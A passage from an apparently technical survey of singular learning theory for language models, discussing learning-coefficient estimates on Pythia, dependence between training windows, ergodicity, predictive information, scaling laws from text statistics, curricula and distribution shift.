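Chen and Murfet interpret the temperature as controlling the resolution of the estimate. They split the distribution of text into patterns of decreasing strength and prove that, under certain conditions, dropping the weakest patterns hardly changes the estimate. As β rises, the estimate should reflect rarer patterns, such as uncommon word pairs. One of their conditions requires the curvature of the loss to be at most 30 at their Pythia settings. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a figure of 150 for a small image network. The interpretation is plausible,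 but the theorem behind it may not apply to Pythia.

### The quantisation experiments

Urdshals and colleagues compared their LLC estimates with how well models tolerate quantisation, the rounding of each weight to one of a limited number of values. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC generally needed more values. For each model, a straight line fitted this relation with an R² of at least 0.98 over a wide range of checkpoints.

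The fits leave out some checkpoints, and there are other exceptions. In the models with up to 70 million parameters, the estimated LLC did not rise smoothly during training. The 14-million-parameter model had a very large estimate at step 90,000, which the researchers attribute to unstable training, and their quantisation method failed on that model and the 70-million-parameter one. When they compressed models by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, Pythia-6.9B's tolerance for compression levelled off late in training while its LLC kept rising. Removing attention heads at random gave curves too rugged to compare with the LLC.

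The theoretical link is loose. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a weight needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits for a loss tolerance of ε. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels, so the argument predicts a straight line for the logarithm, while the researchers fit one to the number of levels itself. Over a short range it is hard to tell the two apart. The predicted size is more of a problem. With λ = 300, 6.9 billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 4 × 10^(−8) bits per weight, and no rounding scheme works with that. The experiment supports the estimate as a relative measure of complexity, and even this support is weaker than R² = 0.98 sounds, because both quantities mostly rise with training time.

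Hoogland and colleagues found that, in a language model with about 3 million parameters, plateaus in the estimated LLC separated periods in which the model learned word pairs, then longer common phrases, and then how to continue patterns from earlier in the window. The same early stages appeared in five training runs with different random seeds. Estimates at high temperature can evidently reflect real changes in a network.

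But neither set of experiments tests the i.i.d. assumption. All the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, so the dependence between windows did not vary. For given weights, the estimate depends on the loss around them, so it would be the same if the training windows had arrived sorted by topic. To test the assumption by varying the dependence, one could train on a million windows from a million documents, train again on a million windows from 100,000 documents, and compare the losses on new documents. For a fully trained Pythia model, the predicted excess loss of 10^(−9) per token at λ = 300 is far too small to measure.

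### Windows from the same document

Long documents are the most obvious source of dependence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how developers typically join the articles of a corpus such as Wikipedia into one stream of tokens and cut it into blocks of equal length. Several short articles can end up in one block, which is harmless because q can include such mixtures. But a long article spreads over several blocks, and these are dependent because if one is about whales, the next probably is too.

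A model that treats windows as independent assigns the wrong joint probability to two dependent windows, even if it gives each window the right probability on its own. The derivatives of the model's log-likelihood for the second window do not have expected value zero given the first, so the martingale argument for correct models fails.

The free energy formula still holds if the documents are independent. Suppose each document fills exactly b windows, the model contains the window distribution q, and Watanabe's other conditions hold for single windows. If each document is treated as one sample, its excess loss is bK(w), which has the same λ and m as K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Watanabe's bound on the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio also holds for documents, with a constant b times as large. His theorem therefore applies to the n/b documents and gives a leading term of λ log(n/b).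 The coefficient of log n is still λ, since λ log b is a constant and goes into the remainder.

The loss on a single window from a new document does change. In a regular model with d parameters, let ρ be the correlation between the log-likelihood derivatives of two windows from the same document. The earlier formula for dependent data then gives an expected excess of

(d/2n) · (1 + (b−1)ρ).

With ten windows per document and ρ = 0.1, this is 1.9 times the i.i.d. value. The 146 million windows would be equivalent to about 77 million independent ones. Real documents vary in length, and a few very long ones could have a large effect.

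Shuffling the windows before training doesn't solve the problem of dependence between windows from the same document. The likelihood is a product over windows, so the posterior after the whole corpus is the same in any order. Taking only one or two windows from each document would help, but it would discard most of the text in long documents.

### Copies and repeated epochs

Duplicated text can be consistent with independent sampling. If a standard software licence has probability 1 in 100,000 under q, independent sampling would produce about 1,460 copies of it among 146 million windows. Copies are a problem when they exist because someone collected the same page several times, since these increase n without adding information.

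A second epoch, or pass through the data, repeats every window in the corpus. Hoogland and colleagues note that setting β = 2 in the posterior amounts to updating twice on every sample. More generally, suppose a Bayesian updates c times on each of n′ distinct, independent windows. The leading penalty in the free energy is still λ log(cn′), with the same coefficient λ. In a correctly specified regular model with d parameters, however, the excess loss on a fresh window stays at about d/(2n′), while the λ/n formula with n = cn′ would give d/(2cn′).

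For example, when the mean of a normal distribution with known variance is estimated from 100 numbers, the expected excess loss after one pass is about 0.005. After a second pass through the same numbers it is still about 0.005, although the formula with n = 200 gives 0.0025. The second pass narrows the posterior without moving its centre closer to the true mean. In singular models, the excess loss after a second pass also depends on a constant that Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation, so λ alone no longer determines it.

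Gradient descent may respond differently from Bayesian learning when data are repeated. A second pass can greatly improve a network that has not yet fitted its data, because the first pass left the optimisation unfinished. Bayesian learning has no optimisation to finish, so comparing epochs in a real network would mix the effect of further optimisation with the effect of repeating the data.

### Longer texts and post-training

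The window argument applies only to spans of up to M tokens. Two sources with the same distribution of 2,048-token windows have the same K and λ, even if characters' names stay consistent over 100,000 tokens in one source but not in the other. A theory that covers longer spans has to treat text as one process, and it usually assumes that the process is ergodic. Urdshals and colleagues think natural language likely violates this assumption.

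They also doubt that the framework can explain what a pretrained model can do, as opposed to how well it compresses internet text. Most tests of ability involve a long answer to a particular prompt, and an average over windows can hide failures on rare prompts. If a certain kind of prompt occurs in one window in a million, an extra nat of loss on each of those windows adds only 10^(−6) to K.

Post-training departs further from the i.i.d. assumption. Fine-tuning on separate prompts with model answers still fits Chen and Murfet's format of i.i.d. pairs, but the pairs have their own distribution, and so their own K and λ. Fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained weights, which need not be near a minimum of the new loss. An LLC measured on pretraining text may therefore describe the wrong loss landscape. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so q changes with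 the weights.

Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain gains from post-training. They think it plausible that the loss and the LLC remain useful leading-order indicators there, but call this an open question. The evidence they cite links changes in the LLC to the appearance of certain algorithmic abilities, for example when transformers learn to sort lists, but it does not come from post-training.

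## Text treated as one long sequence

The window argument covers only dependence within a window. To cover longer spans, one can treat the corpus as a single sequence x_1, x_2, …, where n counts tokens and each token may depend on every earlier one. There are then no independent samples to average over, so one has to average along the sequence instead.

### Entropy rate

Let S(n) be the entropy of a block of n tokens, the expected value of −log p(x_1, …, x_n), where p is the source's own distribution. If the source is stationary, S(n+1) − S(n) is the expected loss of the best possible forecaster after n tokens. This loss can't rise with n, because a forecaster can ignore the oldest token. Its limit is the entropy rate, the lowest loss per token that a forecaster can approach with unlimited context. For the weather chain that switches with probability 0.1, the entropy rate is 0.325 nats per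 day.

The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem connects this expectation to a single run. For a stationary, ergodic source with finitely many symbols, −log p(x_1, …, x_n)/n converges to the entropy rate on almost every run. In the weather example, the average over 1,000 days typically falls within about 0.02 of 0.325, and the average over 100,000 days within about 0.002.

The theorem covers only the part of the loss that grows in proportion to n, so it does not capture the λ log n penalty, which tends to zero when divided by n. On a run of 300 billion tokens, λ = 300 gives a penalty of about 7,900 nats. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the total loss varies by chance by around a million nats. Subtracting nL_n(w0) from the free energy can still isolate the penalty, because both quantities contain nearly the same chance variation.

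### A coin chosen once

Suppose someone picks a coin whose heads probability θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and tosses it forever. Like the copied coin, the sequence is stationary but not ergodic. The share of heads converges to that run's θ rather than to the overall expectation of 1/2. The loss per toss also depends on the coin, converging to 0.69 if θ = 0.5 and to 0.33 if θ = 0.9. The entropy rate is the average of these limits over all coins, which is exactly 0.5, and only runs with θ near 0.2 or 0.8 have a loss that converges close to it.

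Here too, one can condition on θ and apply the i.i.d. theory. More generally, by the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary source is a mixture of ergodic sources, and each run stays with one of them. A free energy formula for a non-ergodic source therefore has to use the K and λ of the component that produced the run.

A document's topic and author resemble θ, because they usually stay the same throughout and a reader infers them along the way. But a corpus joins many documents and the same topics recur, so it is more like a sequence of tosses in which the coin is replaced every 1,000 tosses. Such a sequence looks non-ergodic over a few hundred tosses, but over millions the share of heads settles at 1/2, though more slowly than with independent fair tosses.

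A corpus in chronological order isn't even stationary, because the English of 1600 won't return. Shuffling the documents makes era just another property of each document, like its topic.

No finite text is enough to determine whether its source is ergodic, since a coin replaced every trillion tosses and a coin never replaced can produce the same billion tosses. In practice, which source the model has to predict matters more. After 1,000 tosses of a coin with θ = 0.9, a forecaster's expected excess loss on the next toss is about 0.0005. On a new coin picked at random, the same forecast has an expected loss of 1.20, worse than the 0.69 from guessing 1/2. A model trained on endless text from one author would have the same problem predicting text from other authors.

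### What dependence costs

Even if text is ergodic, learning from it might take more tokens than learning from independent data. Some published bounds suggest that it does, and others include no such increase.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, consider N independent sequences of T tokens each, from a source whose next token depends on the previous ρ. They bound the expected gap between test loss and training loss by

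(2B(1+2ρ) + log d) · √(τ · I(S;W) / (2NT)).

In this bound, d is the vocabulary size, B limits the size of the network's outputs, and I(S;W) is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights. The factor τ is a mixing time multiplied by a constant of at least 4. If the source mixes four times more slowly, the bound doubles. The proof uses the fact that changing one token affects its own loss term and at most ρ later ones. A concentration inequality for Markov chains then limits how far the average loss can deviate from its expectation.

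For the switching chain, this bound is a poor guide to the actual gap. Suppose a statistician estimates the switching probability r by the share of switches in one sequence of 1,000 steps, keeping the estimate slightly away from 0 and 1. Then τ is 4 for r = 1/2 and about 307 for r = 0.01. The information I(S;W) is the entropy of the number of switches, about 4.2 nats for r = 1/2 and 2.6 for r = 0.01. Even with the smallest constants the theorem allows, the bound is 0.6 for r = 1/2 and 4.2 for r = 0.01. The actual gap is about 0.001 in both cases, because each step's chance of a switch is independent of earlier switches, however long the chain stays in one state.

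So a bound that gets worse as the mixing time grows doesn't prove that learning gets worse too. Slow mixing can make the average loss of a fixed model fluctuate more, and the proof of the bound has to allow for this. But in a correct model, the noise that shifts the estimate is a sum of martingale differences, and the variance of that sum doesn't depend on the mixing time.

Kavian and colleagues don't assume that the model contains the source, so their bound must also cover cases in which slow mixing does harm. For example, if the statistician treats the states at r = 0.01 as independent and estimates only how often each occurs, the gap after 1,000 steps is about 0.1, a hundred times the gap for the correct model. Kavian and colleagues' experiments vary the context length but not the mixing time, so they don't separate the cases in which slow mixing does harm from those in which it doesn't.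 On TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, longer contexts reduced both losses but usually reduced the training loss more.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, avoid mixing times altogether. They draw the true parameter θ from the prior and measure how much worse an ideal Bayesian predicts each token than someone who knows θ. The average excess over n tokens is exactly

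I(θ; x_1, …, x_n) / n,

the information that the data carry about θ, divided by n. This follows from the chain rule, because the expected excess on each forecast equals the information that the next token adds about θ. In Watanabe's notation, the numerator is the expected value of F_n − nL_n(w0), averaged over true parameters from the prior.

If θ takes finitely many values, the total excess can't exceed the entropy of θ. For example, if a million authors are equally likely to have written a document, the total excess from not knowing which one did is at most log 10^6 ≈ 13.8 nats, however long the document is.

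For continuous parameters, Jeon and Van Roy replace θ by a noisy copy. The average excess is then at most the information in the copy divided by n, plus the average loss from predicting with the copy instead of θ. They apply this to binary sequences in which the log-odds of the next bit are a weighted sum of terms for the last K bits. At every step, the loss from the noise is at most an eighth of the squared error in the log-odds, whatever the earlier bits were. No average over histories has to converge, so mixing never enters the proof. With p parameters in total, the bound is

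(p/2n) · (1 + log(1 + n/(4p))).

For 10 parameters and 10,000 bits, that is 0.0033 nats per bit. Their bound for logistic regression on independent data has the same form.

They also derive a bound for sequences that a transformer with random weights generates. A transformer with two layers, embeddings of 100 numbers, a vocabulary of 100 and a context of 100 tokens has 40,000 weights. For this transformer, the average excess after a billion tokens is at most 0.0015 nats per token. The coefficient of log n in the bound is 40,000, which is twice the value for a regular model with the same number of weights. The true coefficient is probably lower than even the regular value, since different weights can produce the same transformer.

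Unlike Kavian and colleagues, Jeon and Van Roy measure the loss on the next token of the same sequence, as the free energy does. Their results also assume that the learner has the right prior and computes the posterior exactly. They show that slow mixing need not make a source hard to learn, but they don't cover the case where the model is wrong and has to predict a new sequence.

### Predictive information

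Exact expansions give the leading term of the penalty itself. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) define predictive information as the mutual information between n past observations and the entire future. For a stationary source, it equals the entropy S(n) minus n times the entropy rate, which is the part of S(n) that grows more slowly than n.

In the weather chain, only today's state matters for the future, and the predictive information is 0.37 nats at every n. For the coin chosen once at the start, the predictive information grows as ½ log n and reaches about 3.0 nats after 1,000 tosses. For a regular family with K parameters, also drawn once at the start, it grows as (K/2) log n.

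Bialek and colleagues extend the (K/2) log n result to dependent data under two conditions. First, when the parameters are known, S(n) must equal n times the entropy rate plus a bounded term. Second, the total excess loss from using wrong parameters must grow in proportion to n. Each observation may depend on the whole past, and the mixing time doesn't appear in the coefficient. They show in detail how to control random fluctuations only for independent samples, and argue that the dependent case is very similar. Morawski and colleagues derive an expansion with the same coefficient for weakly dependent regular models. So for correct models, dependence changes at most the lower-order terms.

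If the source has long-range correlations even when its parameters are known, these can add a logarithmic term of their own, and predictive information does not distinguish it from the term due to learning the parameters. For example, the tosses of the coin chosen once, whose bias has to be learned, have the same distribution as a sequence with no unknown parameter in which each toss depends on all earlier ones. In that sequence, the next toss is heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2).

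Bialek and colleagues also connect the coefficient to volume. If the prior density of models with excess loss D behaves like D^((d−2)/2) near D = 0, then d replaces K in the coefficient. Their d is twice Watanabe's λ, and they note that d can be smaller than the number of parameters.

However, averaging over the prior usually hides singularities. In the four-parameter network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), a function drawn from the prior almost surely has λ = 2. Only exceptional functions, such as the zero function (λ = 2/3), have smaller values, and they have probability zero under a continuous prior. Watanabe's theory is most useful when the true function is one of these exceptions.

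### Sources with no finite λ

Predictive information can also grow as a power of n. Roughly, the penalty for learning is the smallest value of

nε − log V(ε)

over all ε, where V(ε) is the prior volume of models with excess loss below ε. A learner who settles for such a model loses nε on the data and pays −log V(ε) to locate it. If V(ε) = ε^λ, the minimum is at ε = λ/n and grows as λ log n. If V(ε) = exp(−B/ε), it is at ε = √(B/n) and equals 2√(Bn).

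Bialek and colleagues find the second kind of behaviour when a learner estimates a smooth probability density on an interval without assuming a formula for it, using a prior that makes steep changes unlikely. If the length of the interval equals the scale of smoothness, the predictive information is roughly ½√n nats, or about 50 after 10,000 observations and 500 after a million. The learner is in effect drawing a histogram with about √n bins, so the number of quantities to estimate grows with the data.

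Morawski and colleagues write that with infinitely many parameters, predictive information may vanish or grow more slowly than a logarithm. In the analysis by Bialek and colleagues, it vanishes only when the prior is too weak for any learning, and in their worked example it grows much faster than a logarithm.

No λ log n term can describe such growth. The learning coefficient is the limit of log V(ε)/log ε, which is infinite for exp(−B/ε). One can still define an effective coefficient as the slope of the penalty against log n. This slope is also about n times the expected excess loss on the next observation. For a penalty of 2√(Bn) with B = 1, the slope is 100 at n = 10,000 and 1,000 at n = 1,000,000, so an estimate of λ based on it would keep increasing with n.

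English shows signs of power-law growth. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and Bialek and colleagues report that Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed the results in 1990 and found a component of S(n) that grows like √n. But Shannon's readers already knew English, so this growth reflects what a long context adds for a competent reader, not how fast a learner picks up the language.

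### Scaling laws from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, relate how much context helps prediction to how fast a model learns. They start from two power laws in the text: the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous k tokens approaches its limit as k^(−γ), and the strongest correlation between tokens k apart falls as k^(−β).

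A training set of n tokens estimates these correlations with random errors of order 1/√n. The correlation at distance k stands out from the noise only if k^(−β) is larger than that, so the longest usable context grows like n^(1/(2β)). If a network quickly learns to use all the context within that range, its remaining excess loss comes from the context beyond it. Substituting the range into k^(−γ) gives an excess loss proportional to

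n^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured γ and β on TinyStories and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 40 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times as much |

Under a λ/n law, twice as much data would be enough to halve the excess.

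To test the prediction, Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate transformers on different amounts of text. On WikiText, the exponent they fitted to the best losses agreed with the prediction, within the uncertainties, across all eight points. On TinyStories, it agreed across at most ten of the first twelve points. They also multiplied the loss at each context length k by k^γ and plotted the result against n/k^(2β), and the curves for different k nearly coincided. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted power, which supports the assumption that learning is quick within the usable range.

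This is good evidence for the mechanism over the range tested, but the longest usable context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond, and the prediction uses only the first. For LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with β between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88. The value of γ comes from the losses of trained networks because nobody can count every possible context directly, although several architectures gave similar values.

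If we use the test loss after n tokens in place of the loss on the next token of one long sequence, these exponents imply that the effective coefficient λ grows like n^0.815 for TinyStories and n^0.859 for WikiText, provided the power laws continue.

### A fixed network and a finite amount of text

The power law can't continue forever for a network of fixed size. A network with d weights has a λ of at most d/2 under an ordinary positive prior. If Watanabe's formula applies, the network's excess loss over the best weights eventually falls as λ/n. The best weights may still have a loss above the entropy rate, and more data won't remove that difference.

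A regular model with 1,000 parameters can illustrate the transition. Give each parameter a standard normal prior, draw the true values from it, and let the loss have curvature 1/j² in the jth direction. Then n times the expected excess loss on the next observation is about

½ Σ n/(n + j²), with j running from 1 to 1,000.

The effective coefficient is 7.6 at n = 100, 73 at n = 10,000, 393 at a million and 498 at 100 million, where the true λ is 500. Until n approaches a million, it grows roughly like √n, as it would for a source with infinitely many parameters, because the data have not yet determined the parameters along directions of low curvature. A power law over a limited range of n therefore doesn't rule out a finite λ.

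The same model gives a rough estimate of when this growth would end for a language model. If the curvatures fall like j^(−s), the power is 1/s and the growth lasts until n is about d^s. For Pythia's 6.9 billion parameters, the power law would end near 3 × 10^11 tokens with the WikiText exponent and near 10^12 with the TinyStories exponent. Pythia was trained on 3 × 10^11 tokens. These estimates use exponents from other texts and set the largest curvature to 1, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, they make it doubtful that even a full training run reaches the range where a fixed λ describes learning.

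Bialek and colleagues suspect the same of animal learning. They estimate that a brain region devoted to object recognition has 5 × 10^9 synapses, while ten years of waking life provide at most about 10^9 glimpses. Because there are fewer examples than synapses, they suggest that it may be more useful to think of the brain as learning an infinitely rich model under a sensible prior than to count its parameters.

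The sums over curvatures that Ji and colleagues computed for Pythia-1B are consistent with this. Inverse temperature multiplies the loss just as sample size does, and the sums still grew roughly as the 0.6th power of inverse temperature at the upper end of the tested range.

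## Curricula and changing data mixtures in the Bayesian theory

In the simplest model of a curriculum, the samples are independent but come from different sources, and the sources' shares may change during training. A language model might be trained mostly on web pages at first and on more code and mathematics later. Watanabe's theorems as stated don't cover this case, because the samples are not identically distributed.

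### Independent samples from several sources

Suppose a schedule fixed in advance decides which source supplies each sample. If source s supplies n_s of the n samples and L_s(w) is the population loss on that source, the expected total loss of w is the sum of the n_s L_s(w). If each share n_s/n settles at a value π_s, the average loss tends to

L_π(w) = Σ_s π_s L_s(w).

This is also the population loss for i.i.d. draws from the overall mixture, which picks source s with probability π_s. Its excess K_π has its own λ and m, and these should appear in the free energy formula.

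The argument is simplest when some parameters are optimal for every source at once. For example, context often distinguishes code from prose, so a large enough language model might predict both well. When such parameters exist, K_π is a weighted sum of the nonnegative excess losses K_s, and changing the weights while keeping them positive multiplies K_π by at most a constant factor. All mixtures that give the same sources positive shares therefore have the same λ and m. The coefficient of log n stays the same even if the shares swing between 20% and 80% forever. Adding a new source can raise λ but can't lower it.

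When the sources disagree, it matters how fast their shares settle. In the earlier example of one fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, the best single heads probability at equal shares is 0.7. If the fair coin's share is ½ + n^(−1/4), it still tends to one half, but the best value for the tosses so far is 0.7 − 0.4n^(−1/4). The free energy falls below the usual formula by about 0.38√n. At n = 10,000 that is 38 nats, while ½ log n is only 4.6. If the shares settle at a rate of 1/√n or faster, they add only a bounded amount to the difference.

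The learning coefficient can also depend on the shares when different parameters fit different sources best. Suppose one source has mean 1 and the other has mean −1, both with variance 1/2, and the model predicts a normal distribution with mean a² and the same variance. With equal shares, the overall mean is 0, so K = a⁴ and λ = 1/4, whereas any other shares give λ = 1/2.

The upper bound still holds when samples have different distributions, because Jensen's inequality uses only the expected loss. Proving the lower bound requires a central limit theorem for independent terms with different distributions. Such theorems hold when no small group of samples dominates the sum, but this proof also requires the convergence to be uniform over the parameter space.

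The λ/n law can fail under a fixed schedule because the data are then less noisy than i.i.d. draws from the mixture. If the two coins strictly alternate, the number of tosses from each isn't random, and the expected excess loss on a toss of a randomly chosen coin is about 0.40/n instead of 0.5/n. The difference disappears if the best parameter matches each source's distribution exactly, because the derivative of the log-likelihood then has expected value zero on each source separately.

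### A source whose share keeps shrinking

The mixture argument breaks down when a source's share tends to zero while its sample count still grows. Let source A produce normal readings with mean a and source B normal readings with mean b, both with variance 1/2. The true values of a and b are 0, and the prior is uniform on the square where both lie between −1 and 1. The excess losses are K_A = a² and K_B = b², so the expected total excess is

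n_A a² + n_B b².

The marginal likelihood splits into one integral over a and one over b. The first shrinks like n_A^(−1/2) and the second like n_B^(−1/2), so the free energy penalty is

½ log n_A + ½ log n_B

plus a bounded term. If B keeps a fixed positive share, both counts grow in proportion to n and the coefficient of log n is 1. If all the data come from A, it is 1/2.

If n_B grows as √n, B's share tends to zero, so the limiting mixture is A alone, with λ = 1/2. But B's term is ½ log √n = ¼ log n, which raises the coefficient of log n to 3/4. With a million samples, of which 1,000 come from B, the two terms add up to 6.9 + 3.5 = 10.4, whereas the limiting mixture gives only 6.9. No fixed mixture of A and B gives 3/4, because λ is 1/2 when B's share is zero and 1 when it is positive.

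The expected losses on the next observation are consistent with this. The expected excess loss is about 1/(2n) for a forecast for A and 1/(2√n) for a forecast for B. Since the next sample comes from B with probability of about 1/(2√n), B adds 1/(4n) to the average, and the total is 3/(4n). For a user who needs B, however, the excess is 1/(2√n), which at n = 1,000,000 is 0.0005, or 1,000 times the excess on A.

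If B stops after 1,000 samples, its penalty stays at 3.5 nats and the coefficient of log n returns to 1/2. At n = 1,000,000, this constant is still half as large as A's penalty. When a source appears only briefly in a curriculum, much of the learning penalty can therefore be in the bounded remainder.

### The posterior ignores order

A product likelihood doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so two curricula that present the same samples in different orders end with the same posterior and free energy.

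Curricula that present the same data in different orders can produce very different intermediate posteriors. Suppose a learner gets 1,000 readings from each of two sources, A and B. If all the readings from A come first, then halfway through, the posterior standard deviation of a is about 0.022, while the posterior of b is still uniform between −1 and 1. If the sources alternate, both standard deviations are about 0.032 at that point. Both standard deviations end at 0.022 under either curriculum.

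The free energies also differ halfway through, when the average penalty is 3.1 nats if A comes first and 5.5 if the sources alternate. Both curricula end at 6.1. Since free energy is a forecaster's total loss, a curriculum can only change when that loss occurs.

Order can therefore affect an exact Bayesian learner only if someone stops training early or uses the model before training ends. With gradient descent, order can affect the final model too. However, *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in fine-tuning runs on a fixed set of mathematics problems, the largest difference between two orders did not reappear when the runs were repeated.

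### A mixture weight that reverses the preferred region

Changing the mixture can also change which of two regions of parameter space the posterior concentrates in. Suppose a simple region has λ = 1, with a loss of 1.00 per sample on source A and 1.10 on source B. A complex region has λ = 3 and losses of 1.05 and 1.02. If B has share π, the complex region's average loss is lower by 0.13π − 0.05, so without the complexity term the posterior would concentrate there whenever π exceeds 38.5%.

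By the local free energy formula, the simple region's free energy minus the complex region's is

n(0.13π − 0.05) − 2 log n,

and the complex region wins when this is positive:

| Share of B | Simple region's loss | Complex region's loss | Difference at n = 1,000 | Difference at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.030 | 1.041 | −24.8 | −128.4 |
| 45% | 1.045 | 1.037 | −5.3 | +66.6 |
| 60% | 1.060 | 1.032 | +14.2 | +261.6 |

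With 1,000 samples, raising the share of B from 45% to 60% reverses the preference between the two regions. The exact threshold is 49.1% at n = 1,000 and 39.9% at n = 10,000, and it approaches 38.5% as n grows. These are expected values. If the difference between the two regions' losses on a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total difference at n = 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 16 nats, so at 45% a single run could easily favour either region.

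The order of the data affects which region leads along the way, but not the final lead. Suppose B supplies 30% of the first 1,000 samples and 60% of the next 1,000. The simple region leads until about sample 1,930, then the complex region overtakes it and ends with a narrow lead of 1.8 nats. If the two halves are swapped, the complex region leads at n = 1,000 and stays ahead, ending with the same lead of 1.8 nats.

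At exactly 38.5%, two predictive distributions are equally good. Watanabe's standard theory excludes this case by assuming that all optimal parameters give the same distribution. The posterior can favour whichever parameter region fits the sample better, and the difference between the two regions' total losses varies by order √n. If the per-sample difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 and n = 1,000,000, favouring the better-fitting region lowers the expected free energy by about 200 nats, far more than the logarithmic terms. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) derives the free energy and generalisation loss for such ties and finds terms that the usual formulas lack.

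### Predicting the effect of a new mixture

To learn how a small change in the mixture would move the posterior, one doesn't have to train again. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines a susceptibility for this purpose. Take some function φ(w) of the weights (here φ is not the prior), and move a small share h of the training distribution to another source. The derivative of the posterior average of φ with respect to h, at h = 0, is

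−nβ · Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L′ is the loss on the other source, L is the loss on the original mixture, and the covariance is over the original posterior. The paper's definition also divides by nβ.

In the example with means a and b, the posterior average of b² is 0.001 when the shares are equal and nβ = 1,000. The formula gives a derivative of −0.001 for a move toward B, so replacing a tenth of the mixture with B should lower the average by about 0.0001. The exact drop is 0.00009.

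Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this calculation backwards. They choose a change in the model and solve for the re-weighting of the data that should produce it. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they targeted the induction circuit, which continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the context. Raising the weight of the relevant tokens made the circuit form sooner, and lowering it delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming.

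In their other main experiment, transformers classify strings of brackets. A transformer can reach perfect accuracy on the training data either by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by checking only that there are equally many of each kind. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affects the LLC of each solution and re-weighted the data to raise the LLC of the unwanted one. The share of retrained models that used each method shifted as they intended.

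The experiment supports the method, but it is less clear that the learning coefficient itself changed. If a solution minimises the loss on each training string, re-weighting the strings with positive weights changes K near that solution by at most a constant factor and leaves its exact λ the same. Re-weighting can still change the curvature of the loss, which affects both the bounded term of the free energy and any LLC estimate at high temperature. For example, quadrupling the curvature in 1,000 directions adds 1,000 · ½ log 4, or about 693 nats, to the free energy without changing λ. At realistic sample sizes, this could easily change which of two solutions has the lower free energy.

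Wang and Murfet also assume that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis and count their results as further evidence for it.

### Training on one distribution and testing on another

When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, the posterior concentrates where the excess training loss K_train(w) is small, but test error depends on the excess test loss K_test(w).

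In a regular model that is correct on both distributions, the expected test excess after n samples is about

(1/2n) · tr(J_test J_train^(−1)),

where each J is the matrix of second derivatives of the corresponding loss. If the distributions are the same, the trace is d and the usual d/(2n) returns. In the example with means a and b, if B supplies 10% of the training data but half of the test data, the excess is 2.8/n instead of 1/n.

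If training never constrains a parameter that the test predictions depend on, more data can't help. A learner trained only on A keeps a uniform posterior for b, so its predictions for B have an excess loss of about 0.06 nats at every n.

In singular models, a change of distribution can also slow the rate of learning. Suppose a model predicts a mean of a³ at one input and a at another, with noise variance 1/2, a true value of a = 0 and a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If every training sample uses the first input, then K_train = a⁶ and λ = 1/6, so the excess loss there is about 1/(6n). But the posterior for a has a width of order n^(−1/6), and K_test = a² at the second input, so the test excess averaged over data sets is about 0.13n^(−1/3). At n = 1,000,000, that is 0.0013, or more than 7,000 times the excess on the training input. λ is small because the training input barely distinguishes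 small values of a from 0, so the small λ does not mean that a is easy to learn.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays the same. *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues, 2007) derives an upper bound on the Bayesian generalisation error under such a shift in a very general setting. Its main finding is that lower-order terms, which can be ignored when the training and test distributions agree, become important when they differ.

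By the chain rule, the expected loss on a test sample is the expected free energy of n training samples plus that test sample, minus the expected free energy of the n training samples alone. One extra sample doesn't change the coefficient of log n, so in the a³ example almost the whole test excess of 0.13n^(−1/3) must come from the remainder terms. So λ for the training distribution is not enough to predict the test error. Yamazaki and colleagues also propose a variant of the free energy for choosing models and prior settings under a given change of distribution.

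When the model is wrong, the best parameters can also differ between training and test data. Suppose the true relation is y = x² with noise variance 1, and the model is a straight line wx. Inputs are either 1 or 3, with 90% ones in the training data and 90% threes in the test data. The best slope is 2 for the training data and 2.98 for the test data, and a learner that converges to 2 has an excess test loss of 3.9 nats.

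Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues explain the standard remedy in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008). It multiplies each training sample's log-likelihood by the ratio of the test density to the training density at that sample's input. In the example, samples at x = 3 get a weight of 9, samples at x = 1 get a weight of 1/9, and the best slope becomes 2.98. The main difficulty is estimating the ratio, which is usually unknown.

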